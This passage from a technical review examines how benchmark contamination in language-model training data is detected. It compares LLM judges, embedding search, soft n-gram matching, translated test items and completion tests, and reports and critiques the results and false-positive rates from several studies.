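| Nearly word for word | 100% | 100% |
| Same task in other words | 100% | 96.5% |
| Test item is a special case of the training text | 69.6% | 83.5% |
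| Training text solves only part of the test item | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related technique only | 0% | – |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge rarely missed a close copy, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training text was a more general problem. Spiesberger and colleagues give these misses as another reason their duplicate counts are too low.

The false-positive rates are less certain than they look because they come from small samples. The researchers labelled 20 MBPP pairs in most categories and ran the judge ten times on each pair, so 5.5% means 11 wrong verdicts out of 200. A single pair that the judge got wrong every time would account for ten of those 11. The 4.3% for CodeForces is one pair out of 23.

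### Searching for rare copies

A judge with a false-positive rate of 5.5% can work well on a short list of documents but not on a whole corpus. Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 400 true duplicates of one test item, which is the rate of 4 in 10,000 that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP. Assume that the judge catches 80% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5.5% of all other documents. On the whole corpus, it would flag 320 duplicates and about 55,000 other documents. On a shortlist of the closest 1,000 documents that contains all 400 duplicates, it would flag 320 duplicates and 33 other documents.

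| What the judge reads | True duplicates | Other documents | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced test of 200 pairs | 100 | 100 | 80 | 5 or 6 | 94% |
| The whole corpus | 400 | 999,600 | 320 | about 55,000 | 0.6% |
| The shortlist of 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 320 | 33 | 91% |
| A shortlist of 1,000 with only half the duplicates | 200 | 800 | 160 | 44 | 78% |

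The judge is equally accurate in every row, so its precision varies only with the share of duplicates in what it reads. The last row drops the assumption that the shortlist is complete. Recall then falls to 40% (160 of 400), and even a perfect judge could not raise it above 50%.

The 5.5% false-flag rate comes from texts that the embedding search had already picked out as similar. Most documents in a corpus are unrelated to the test item and easier to reject, so the judge would probably make fewer than 55,000 false flags. But to reach 90% precision on the whole corpus, it could wrongly flag only about 1 document in 28,000, and 190 labelled pairs are too few to establish such a low rate. The assumption that the shortlist is complete is optimistic, since some duplicates probably score too low to be included.

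The same arithmetic limits confidence in the CodeForces result. The judge may have read up to 234,000 pairs, matching each of 468 problems with 100 texts from each of five datasets. Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed 1,150 of these pairs as duplicates, but a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about as many false flags. The judge made no errors on the related and unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but there were only 23 of each, so the sample could easily miss a rate that low. The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed some of the errors.

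Spiesberger and colleagues want developers to replace similarity thresholds with a small open model that recognises duplicates, and they trained two prototypes on their judge's labels. In a validation set of CodeForces pairs, the 20-billion-parameter version found 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other pairs, a false-positive rate of 0.8%. At these rates, it would make about 330 correct flags and 7,800 false ones on the invented corpus.

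A developer could tolerate losing 7,800 documents in a million when checking for one test item. But if the model checked every document against all 468 CodeForces problems and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 97% of harmless documents at least once. Real errors would overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but even a good classifier needs a shortlist of likely matches.

### Combined pipelines

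Some developers now run a text search and an embedding search on the same data. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes how Cisco's developers did this. After searching for exact copies and 8-token matches, they compared embeddings and kept pairs with a cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.95. They ignored pairs above 0.95 because they expected the exact search to have found them already. A language model then judged a subset of the remaining matches.

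The developers had raised the threshold to 0.8 because security texts generally resemble each other. The texts share technical terms, and the developers suspect that embedding models have seen too little security text to make fine distinctions. For example, the embedding search matched the test question "How do you prevent SQL injection?" with a request for a short article about checking user input.

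The table shows how many benchmark items the embedding search flagged in several public training collections, and how many the judge confirmed.

| Training collection | Benchmark | Flagged by embeddings | Confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval | 100% | 46.3% |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | 82.99% | 4.4% |
| Tülu 3 | MATH | 52.58% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3 | SecBench (security) | 23.87% | 0.2% |
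| Alpaca | CyberMetric-500 (security) | 33.20% | 2.2% |
| OpenOrca | GSM8K | 90.60% | 0.8% |
| Open-Platypus | MATH | 99.78% | 91.0% |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM (security) | 91.50% | 74.9% |

The last two rows serve as a check because the creators of those collections disclosed using benchmark items. The judge confirmed most of the flags in those rows and rejected most of them in the others, with higher false alarm rates for school mathematics than for security. A threshold of 0.8 without a judge would have flagged 83% of GSM8K as present in Tülu 3. Some of the gap between flagged and confirmed matches may come from matches the judge never saw, since the developers describe checking only a subset.

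The embedding stage cannot replace the text search. In Primus-Reasoning, the search for exact copies found 83.1% of CTIBench-RCM, while the judge confirmed 74.9%.

*IronLLM* divided the work by type of data. For the pretraining data, it searched for 5-grams, giving rarer ones more weight, and kept candidates with a retrieval score above 0.3. It then combined question and answer overlap with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, as Decon does for items without a passage. It counted an item as contaminated if the combined score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap was at least 0.5, and settled borderline cases with benchmark-specific rules and by hand.

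The embedding search covered only the fine-tuning data. Pairs with a similarity above 0.8 went to a language-model judge and then to human reviewers, who counted a pair only if both items had the same meaning and tested the same thing. On most benchmarks, scores on the full set and the clean subset differed by at most 2.5 points. But only the 5-gram search covered the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which included synthetic question-and-answer pairs, so test items that appeared there in reworded form could still be in the supposedly clean subsets.

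### Cost, and a softer text search

Embedding search takes far more computation than text search because a neural network has to process every chunk of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100s, Nvidia processors built for AI work, to embed 260 GB of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. At that speed, embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take the same processors roughly 200 days.

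Comparing the embeddings afterwards takes much less computation. The shortlist keeps the number of pairs to judge manageable. Each test item had about 350 million candidate texts, so judging every pair for CodeForces would have required about 164 billion verdicts instead of at most 234,000.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) offers a compromise that takes less compute, a text search that tolerates similar words. It gives each word its own embedding and looks for phrases that match the query word by word, in the same order. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympics gold medallist" (89.1% similarity) and "olympics silver medalist" (84.8%).

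The number of similar phrases grows very quickly with query length, so the program builds them one word at a time. It lists the words similar to the first query word, keeps those that occur in the corpus, extends each with candidates for the next word, and again drops phrases the corpus does not contain. A phrase's similarity stays close to that of its worst-matching word. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62 because "gold" and "bronze" score 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" score 0.85. Extra or missing words lower the score, but common words such as "the" lower it only slightly.

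Yoneda and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens (6.7 TB) of web text in 53.8 hours on one server. At the speed Spiesberger and colleagues achieved, embedding that much text would take eight H100s about 52 days. The index takes up 21.6 TB of disk space, and 95% of soft searches finish within 0.28 seconds.

To test the search on leakage, they took 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks and looked up every run of 10 tokens. They called a question dirty if at least 80% of its runs had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions (13.2%), and soft matching added 36. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be leaks and 7 (19%) to be false positives.

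That share depends on the definition of leakage. Of the 29 leaks, 18 were nearly the same text, with changes such as an added comma. The other 11 used the same template with new numbers. For instance, a MATH question about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11 matched a web page that had the same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution. An auditor who, like Xin's reviewers, does not count such templates as leaks would call 18 of the 36 additional flags correct.

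The soft search raised the number of flagged questions by only about a tenth, and Yoneda and colleagues did not plant known copies to measure how many it misses. The search compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". The reworded duck-egg question replaces whole phrases and reorders its clauses, so the search would probably miss it too.

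## Translated test items

A translation keeps the meaning of a test item but replaces almost every word. The German version of the baker question shares only the numerals 12, 8 and 70 with the English original, and no two of them are adjacent, so even a search for pairs of words finds nothing. Names and formulas can also survive, although a Chinese or Arabic version usually respells the names. Embedding search also fails if the embedding model was trained on only one of the languages, because its training didn't link "Brötchen" to "rolls". That is why one of the embedding models Yang and colleagues tested found so few of the Chinese MMLU questions.

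A language model trained on many languages does link them, so it may benefit from a leak that neither kind of search can find.

### Test sets in seven languages

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study devoted to this kind of leak. It used two multilingual models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, and the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MathQA. Llama 3 translated each test set into seven languages. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each model on each translated test set, going through the data 36 times, and tested it on the original English questions.

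| Model | Benchmark | Clean model | Trained on the English test | Trained on French, German, Italian or Spanish | Trained on Chinese, Japanese or Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3–80.6 | 66.2–71.1 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 91.6 | 61.2–79.9 | 46.2–66.3 |
| | MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 88.2–95.1 | 81.7–86.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 73.2–77.5 | 62.0–67.9 |
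| | ARC-Challenge | 64.2 | 97.0 | 61.2–69.4 | 52.6–84.0 |
| | MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 88.1–90.4 | 77.0–79.8 |

Every translation raised the English scores on MMLU, by 1.4 to 17.4 points, and on MathQA, by at least 38 points. Part of the difference is probably because MathQA's answer options are mostly numerals, which look the same in every version. On ARC-Challenge, 7 of the 14 copies scored lower than the clean model, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translations.

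European languages generally transferred better to English, perhaps because they share more word pieces with it. German was an exception on MMLU, where it barely helped Llama. Thirty-six passes through a whole test set is far more exposure than a model would normally get, so the experiment shows that a leak can cross languages but not how large the effect usually is.

Yao and colleagues then tried three published detectors that need only the model. All three look for traces of the English wording.

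- Shared likelihood checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled order. It flagged 1 of the 42 copies trained on translations. At the 5% significance level, 42 tests of clean models would produce about two false alarms, so this one detection means little. The method also missed four of the six copies trained on the English tests.
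- Guided prompting hides one answer option and asks the model to supply it. No model succeeded more than 8.2% of the time, and the highest rate came from a clean one.
- N-gram accuracy gives the model a question and measures how closely its continuation matches the printed options. The copies trained on English scored 33–73%, compared with 5–22% for clean models. But 41 of the 42 copies trained on translations scored below their clean model.

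### Replacing the wrong answers

Yao and colleagues' own test, choice confusion, replaces each question's wrong options with the correct answers to other questions and shuffles the options. For example, an item might ask which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis and offer oxygen, nitrogen, helium and carbon dioxide. The altered version might offer Jupiter, the French Revolution, carbon dioxide and the mitochondrion. This version is easier for anyone who understands the question, since only one option is a gas, but harder for a model that has only memorised which answers are correct, because all four were correct answers in its training data.

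The clean models gained between 5.7 and 26.3 points on the altered benchmarks. Of the 42 copies trained on translations, the test flagged 41, which gained less than their clean model or lost points. The Llama copies trained on translated MMLU lost between 9 and 43 points. The test missed only the Llama copy trained on the German version of ARC-Challenge, whose English score had risen by just 0.3 points, so there was almost no inflation to detect. The test flagged all seven copies whose ARC-Challenge scores had fallen, so it responds to the exposure, or to damage from the heavy training, even when the score is not inflated.

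The result is harder to interpret for an ordinary model, which has no uncontaminated version for comparison. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points, however well it understands the questions. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because its score rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model may have been unable to handle the test format.

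### Increasing doses of Arabic

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on English training data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of an Arabic translation of the MMLU test. They measured each model's score on the English test and its agreement, the share of questions for which it chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French.

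| Model | Measure | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | English MMLU | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| | Agreement | 23.9 | 28.3 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | English MMLU | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| | Agreement | 9.0 | 57.4 | 79.9 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English MMLU | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| | Agreement | 17.6 | 38.0 | 52.6 | 34.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | English MMLU | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
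| | Agreement | 27.4 | 42.6 | 72.3 | 85.1 |

English scores rose with every increase in Arabic data, by 2.8 to 11.3 points in total. Two detectors designed for English text mostly missed the leakage. TS-Guessing, which hides a wrong option and checks whether the model restores it to its original position, gave a strong signal only for Llama. Min-K%++, which uses token probabilities, did no better than chance on MMLU.

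The same procedure gave mixed results on XQuAD, a reading test. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended with higher scores, but Mistral's score fell from 0.30 to 0.11 at full exposure. XQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so having seen the question helps a model less.

Some of the MMLU gain may not come from leaked answers. The Arabic items were added to a fixed amount of English data, so models with more exposure also had more training, a weakness that Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Llama's scores suggest that the extra training matters. Llama gained 4.9 points from the first 10% of the test. If training had helped only with the exposed questions, Llama would have had to learn nearly three quarters of those it would otherwise have got wrong. At full exposure, the same calculation gives only 15%. A more likely explanation for the early gain is that the extra training improved Llama's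 answers to questions it had not seen.

Abbas and colleagues propose treating agreement across three languages as a warning sign of leakage. They compare it with the 6.25% expected from a model that guesses independently in each language (1/4 × 1/4). But a competent model exceeds that figure without any leak. If it answers 80% of questions correctly in each language, it must answer at least 40% of them correctly, and therefore identically, in all three.

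A model can also agree with itself across languages by repeating the same errors. At full exposure, Gemma gave the same answer in all three languages on 85.1% of questions but answered only 28.4% correctly in English. If its accuracy was similar in the agreement test, it gave the same wrong answer in all three languages on at least 57% of questions. This could come from a habit of choosing the same letter, but not from recalling the correct answers.

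Mistral is the main exception to the pattern. It had the largest gain in score but the smallest change in agreement, so an auditor relying on agreement would suspect it least. Agreement also fell in Llama and Qwen between 50% and 100% exposure. Abbas and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic for behaviour consistent with contamination and say their contribution "is not a membership test".

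### How often translated copies occur

Of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues sorted by form, only 1.0–1.6% were translations into another natural language, while copies in another programming language reached 7.9% for MBPP. Olmo 3's corpus is mainly English, so a multilingual corpus would probably contain more translations. The Nemotron developers removed Chinese versions of competition problems from their candidate training data, so translations do reach such data.

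One MBPP task is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value. Its duplicate in the training data is a short piece of Python code under a Chinese comment describing the same task. The benchmark's solution sorts from highest to lowest, while the training code sorts from lowest to highest, so a model that copied the training code could still fail the test.

Another MBPP task asks for a function that reverses the vowels in a text, and the training data contains a Java version. A comment in the Java file dates it to 2018, three years before MBPP appeared, so its author cannot have translated the benchmark. The Java solution may still teach a model the steps it needs in Python.

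Some benchmark designers translate test items to prevent contamination. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, converts existing programming tests into other languages. This makes word-for-word matches less likely, but the task and the structure of its solution stay the same.

Machine translation tests can also leak across language pairs, because they contain the same sentences in many languages. A model trained on French-to-German pairs has already seen the German reference answers for Spanish-to-German, so its score on that untrained pair can rise too. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) studies FLORES, a widely used test of this kind, by comparing Bloomz, whose documented training data includes FLORES, with a Llama 3.1 model that is reportedly uncontaminated.

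*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) points out that when a language's evaluation rests on one translated dataset, contamination invalidates the only evidence of competence in that language. It also reports a quiz that tested whether seven models recognised benchmark items, across 85 combinations of dataset and language. Recognition was generally higher for English, but the paper concludes that no single method is enough to detect multilingual contamination.

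### Multilingual search and translated indexes

A multilingual embedding model can match texts across languages, as Yang and colleagues' tests on Chinese questions showed, but high similarity does not prove copying. *MultiSynt/MT* used such a model to compare benchmark items with its translated corpus and with web text originally written in the target languages. For most benchmarks, the nearest neighbours included more translated documents than native ones. The paper treats this as a sign that the translated corpus covers similar subjects, and does not count the neighbours as leaks.

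Another remedy is to translate the test set and add the translations to the n-gram index. This takes little computation compared with translating the training data. Putting MMLU's 14,042 questions into 36 languages produces about 500,000 questions, a tiny amount of text next to a training corpus. But the search will find only copies that use nearly the same translation. Another translator might render the baker question as follows:

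"Ein Bäcker belegt 12 Bleche mit jeweils 8 Brötchen und verkauft davon 70. Wie viele Brötchen sind noch da?"

The longest run of words this version shares with the earlier German version is the four-word "8 Brötchen und verkauft". A translated index can therefore miss a differently worded translation, just as an English index can miss a reworded item.

The method works better when a benchmark has a published translation that people copy word for word. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes separate 13-gram searches for English and French benchmarks. Removing the matches slightly lowered the English models' scores but not the French models' scores. Such a search covers only languages in which the auditor has a version of the test.

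### Filtering before translation

Developers who create multilingual data by machine translation can search the English source for test items before translating it, while the items still have their original wording. *MultiSynt/MT* is a corpus of about 155 million English web documents translated into 36 languages. Its developers searched the English documents for runs of 8 to 13 words from 32 benchmarks. They flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02% of the total (the paper incorrectly gives 0.0002%). Two thirds of the matches were with BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, so many of them may be quotations from Wikipedia.

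However, the developers used this filter only for the control experiment described earlier, and released the translated corpus unfiltered because they judged the risk to be low. The experiment does not settle whether they were right, because it used a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on English text and tested it on five English benchmarks. It did not measure whether translated copies raise scores on English or translated tests.

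If every flagged document was translated into all 36 languages, the corpus contains about 1.26 million translations of flagged documents. Searching for the English test items would miss nearly all of them. But each translation includes its source document's identifier, so a user can filter the English documents and delete the corresponding translations.

This approach still depends on matching the English wording. If a source document contains a reworded test question, the filter keeps it and the translation system produces 36 more versions. The filter also does not affect translated test items that other people have posted online, which enter a training corpus through ordinary web crawls.

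## Asking the model to complete the test question

An auditor who cannot search the training data can run a completion test by giving the model the first part of a test item and comparing its continuation with the true ending. If the model reproduces an ending that nobody could guess, the item was probably in its training data.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two models the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the first 40% of a problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the benchmark, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors. Nothing in the prefix points to 2²⁴, so Qwen is very unlikely to have guessed it.

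### Scoring the continuation

Auditors usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so that the result is repeatable. The strictest score is exact match, which requires the model's continuation to reproduce the question's ending word for word.

ROUGE-L is more lenient. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that list divided by the length of the true ending, and precision is the length of the list divided by the length of the continuation. The ROUGE-L score is usually the F1 of the two. If the auditor first cuts the continuation to the length of the true ending, all three are equal.

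For example, a 60% prefix of the 18-word baker question is the first 11 words, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells", which leaves seven for the model to complete. The continuations below are invented.

| Continuation, cut to seven words | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70 rolls. How many rolls are left?" | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| "60 rolls. How many rolls are left?" | 6 | 0.86 | No |
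| "20 of them. How many rolls are" | 4 | 0.57 | No |

At a threshold of 0.75, ROUGE-L flags the second continuation, although the model got the only word that couldn't be guessed wrong. A good model could write the other six words without having seen the question.

### Early completion tests

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, named the benchmark in the prompt and asked the model to finish the item exactly as it appears there. In one item from WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a dog chases a cat up a tree. GPT-4 completed it word for word with "The cat waited at the top." When the prompt left out the benchmark's name, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence of its own.

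The researchers tested ten items from each of 14 dataset splits and flagged a split if a GPT-4 judge found one exact or two nearly exact completions. The judge's verdicts agreed with those of two human readers on all 14 splits when GPT-4 was the model tested, and on 13 when it was GPT-3.5. But the readers applied the same rule to the same completions, so their agreement does not show that the completions came from leaked data. Some separate support comes from a test in which the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets and it then reproduced at least one item from each. However, the rule can also flag clean splits by accident. If clean items produced an accidental exact match 5% of the time, it would flag about 40% of clean splits.

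Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, introduced a tool called BenBench and tested 31 models on GSM8K and MATH. They joined each question to its solution, cut the text at five random points and checked whether the model predicted the next 5 or 10 tokens. For a looser comparison, they counted a ROUGE-L score above 0.75 as a match. They also compared each model's accuracy on the original benchmarks with its accuracy on versions reworded by ChatGPT, which it had not seen. Qwen-1.8B predicted all five 5-token runs correctly in 25 MATH test problems.

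BenBench had trouble detecting a known leak. Aquila2-34B was accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, but it wrote "The answer is" where the benchmark has "####". Its training data probably contained a reformatted copy, so its continuations did not match the original.

### The Qwen results

Wu and colleagues asked why Qwen models scored higher on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with random rewards, but Llama models did not. They suspected the training was bringing out memorised answers. The table gives the percentage of question endings that two of the models reproduced exactly.

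| Benchmark | Items | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 40% prefix | 60% | 80% | Llama 3.1 8B: 40% prefix | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 endings but none from the two newer benchmarks. It also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% correctly, but it is a poor comparison because it answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly in the same set-up. The instruction-tuned version of Llama answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones correctly. A correct answer to a shortened problem is therefore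 weaker evidence of leakage than a reproduced ending.

In the 80% column, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 endings exactly, although the contest took place after the model's release. An exact match at 80% therefore does not by itself show leakage.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, nevertheless call the test "high-precision" and want it included in a minimum standard for reporting results. As a control, they ran it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that they treat as unseen. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage there, which supports the view that they had memorised the mathematics problems. But when given the first 80% of each SimpleQA question, all four models reproduced between 12% and 23% of the endings exactly, so many endings must be easy to guess.

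### How often unseen text matches

To interpret a match rate, an auditor needs to know how often the model completes similar text it has not seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The test used 5,000 passages from before the training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, each with a 50-token prefix. The model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token endings it had trained on, compared with 1.84% of the unseen ones. Prediction therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and nearly zero.

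Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured the same effect in benchmark audits, using seven models with downloadable weights: two Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3, and two "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models on the output of its larger R1 model. Anand followed the procedure of Wu and colleagues with prefixes of 40%, 60% and 80%, and flagged an item if ROUGE-L was at least 0.75.

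The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems flagged at a 60% prefix, by the number of words left for the model to supply.

| Model | 8 or fewer (178 problems) | 9–14 (162) | 15–24 (105) | 25 or more (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
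| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 11.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0 |

Depending on the model, 49% to 73% of all flags came from endings of eight words or fewer. Shorter endings are easier to guess and contain less text that could show the model had memorised the item.

For negatives, Anand used the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. All seven models predate AIME 2026. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 could have seen AIME 2025, and similar versions of some of its problems were online before the contest, so those 30 problems are slightly less certain negatives.

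With a 60% prefix, ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of problems across all seven models. The rate was highest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 4 of 60 problems (6.7%). Exact match flagged nothing at 40% or 60%. At 80%, ROUGE-L flagged 13.1% and exact match 8.6%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the model has left to complete at 80%. On AIME 2026 alone, exact match still flagged 6.2%, including at least one problem for every model.

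The absence of exact matches at 60% supports the main finding of Wu and colleagues, since accidental matches cannot plausibly explain a rate of 54.6%. But 60 problems are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. Anand's 95% interval for exact match at 40% and 60% runs up to 0.9%, but it treats the 420 pairs of model and problem as independent, even though all seven models completed the same 60 problems. If each problem is counted once, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 6%. AIME problems also tend to be longer than MATH problems, so a 60% prefix leaves more words to reproduce. The false-positive rate is therefore probably higher on MATH-500.

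### Why the endings are predictable

Stock phrases may explain some correct completions. "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training corpus. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) propose a correction for such endings. They divide the probability of an ending after its own prefix by its average probability after other prefixes. "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by", but it is also common elsewhere, so its ratio is lower than that of an ending that fits only one text. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria had labelled as memorised failed this test.

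Anand looked for stock phrases by comparing each continuation with the endings of other MATH-500 problems of similar length. Anand kept a flag only if the continuation matched its own problem's ending better than it matched 99% of the others. Before running the experiment, Anand predicted that at least 30% of the 384 flags would disappear, but only 21% did. Most of the other short matches seem to come from the problem itself, for example when its last words repeat a quantity that the prefix already defined. Tiwari and colleagues' ratio would not remove these, because such an ending is likely only after its own prefix.

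### Comparing with other model families

If the start of a question makes its ending predictable, models from different developers should all be able to complete it. Anand therefore calibrated each model against models from other families. The four families are Qwen2.5, the distilled models, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. A flag counts as specific to a model if that model's ROUGE-L is at least 0.75 and the median ROUGE-L for models from the other families is below 0.5. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems flagged before and after this calibration.

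| Model | 40% prefix | 60% prefix | 80% prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.0 → 9.8 | 22.6 → 11.4 | 35.8 → 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.4 → 3.6 | 14.6 → 5.8 | 24.6 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.6 → 0.8 | 9.4 → 1.4 | 21.8 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.8 → 0.4 | 6.6 → 0.6 | 13.2 → 1.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.8 → 0.2 | 9.8 → 1.6 | 19.2 → 3.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.6 → 0.2 | 5.8 → 0.8 | 14.2 → 1.8 |
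| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 2.4 → 0.4 | 8.0 → 1.6 | 18.2 → 1.8 |

Before calibration, the flag rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly triples between the 40% and 80% prefixes. After calibration, it stays close to 11%, which is what we would expect if the remaining flags reflect memorization of particular problems. Calibration lowers the rates for the other model families to 3.4% or less.

Calibration also removes flags for real leaks that several model families share. MATH is a popular benchmark, and if most developers' training data contained the same problem, most models could complete it and calibration would remove the flag. Four of the five models used to calibrate Qwen2.5 are Qwen models or descend from one, which makes shared leaks more likely. The calibrated figures therefore probably understate how many problems the models recall.

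### What the test misses

The distilled models are the clearest sign that completion tests miss leaks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reproduced only 2.6% of the endings exactly, compared with 54.6% for its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model may still benefit from the leaked problems even though it no longer reproduces them. Anand says this is consistent with a missed leak but doesn't prove one, because nobody has measured how much of the benefit survives distillation.

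Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B show a similar drop. Given the first 60% of each problem, the base model reproduced 43.6% of the endings, and the model after assistant training reproduced 7.4%. Both answered 74.0% of the complete problems correctly. Tests based on token probabilities do not need the model to write out the ending, although reinforcement learning can weaken them too.

Anand also checked whether Olmo 3 was flagged on the problems that appear in its training data. No searchable index of Olmo 3's corpus existed, so Anand searched the corpus of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each problem. Of the 346 problems that were long enough, 183 (52.9%) had a match, but only 28 had one in DCLM-baseline, a collection of filtered web pages. Olmo 3 was flagged on 1 of those 28 problems and on 16 of the 163 with no match in either corpus.

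This comparison cannot give a miss rate. Most of the matches were in mathematics data. Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark problems from that kind of data, though not from the pretraining data, so a problem in OLMo 2's corpus may be missing from Olmo 3's. The DCLM group is also small. If the flag rate were the same in both groups, a sample of 28 would contain one flag or none about 22% of the time. Anand suggests repeating the test on OLMo 2, since its full corpus is searchable.

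Commercial chat models may not attempt the completion. *KMMMU* (2026), a paper on a Korean benchmark of questions with images, reports giving three leading models the first 35% of each question. The models mostly refused or continued the text loosely, even when the prompt named the exam and its year. The paper reports no strong evidence of memorisation, but the refusals are not evidence against it either.

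### Recommended settings

Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of each question and using exact match rather than a ROUGE-L threshold. Auditors should report flags by the number of words left for the model to complete, or require at least 15. They should also run the test on newer questions in a similar style, publish the false-positive rate, and calibrate against other model families. Anand advises treating a negative result as weak evidence against leakage.

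With a 60% prefix, only 160 of the 500 MATH-500 problems have at least 15 words left to complete, so requiring that length excludes two thirds of the benchmark. A 40% prefix leaves longer endings but gives the model less context, and the exact-match rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falls from 8.8% to 3.6%. Exact match also misses copies whose formatting has changed, as happened with Aquila2.

Tu and colleagues propose a standard that requires at least one clean benchmark with no sign of reproduced endings, even with long prefixes. AIME 2026 would not meet this requirement at an 80% prefix for any of Anand's seven models, although none of them could have trained on it.

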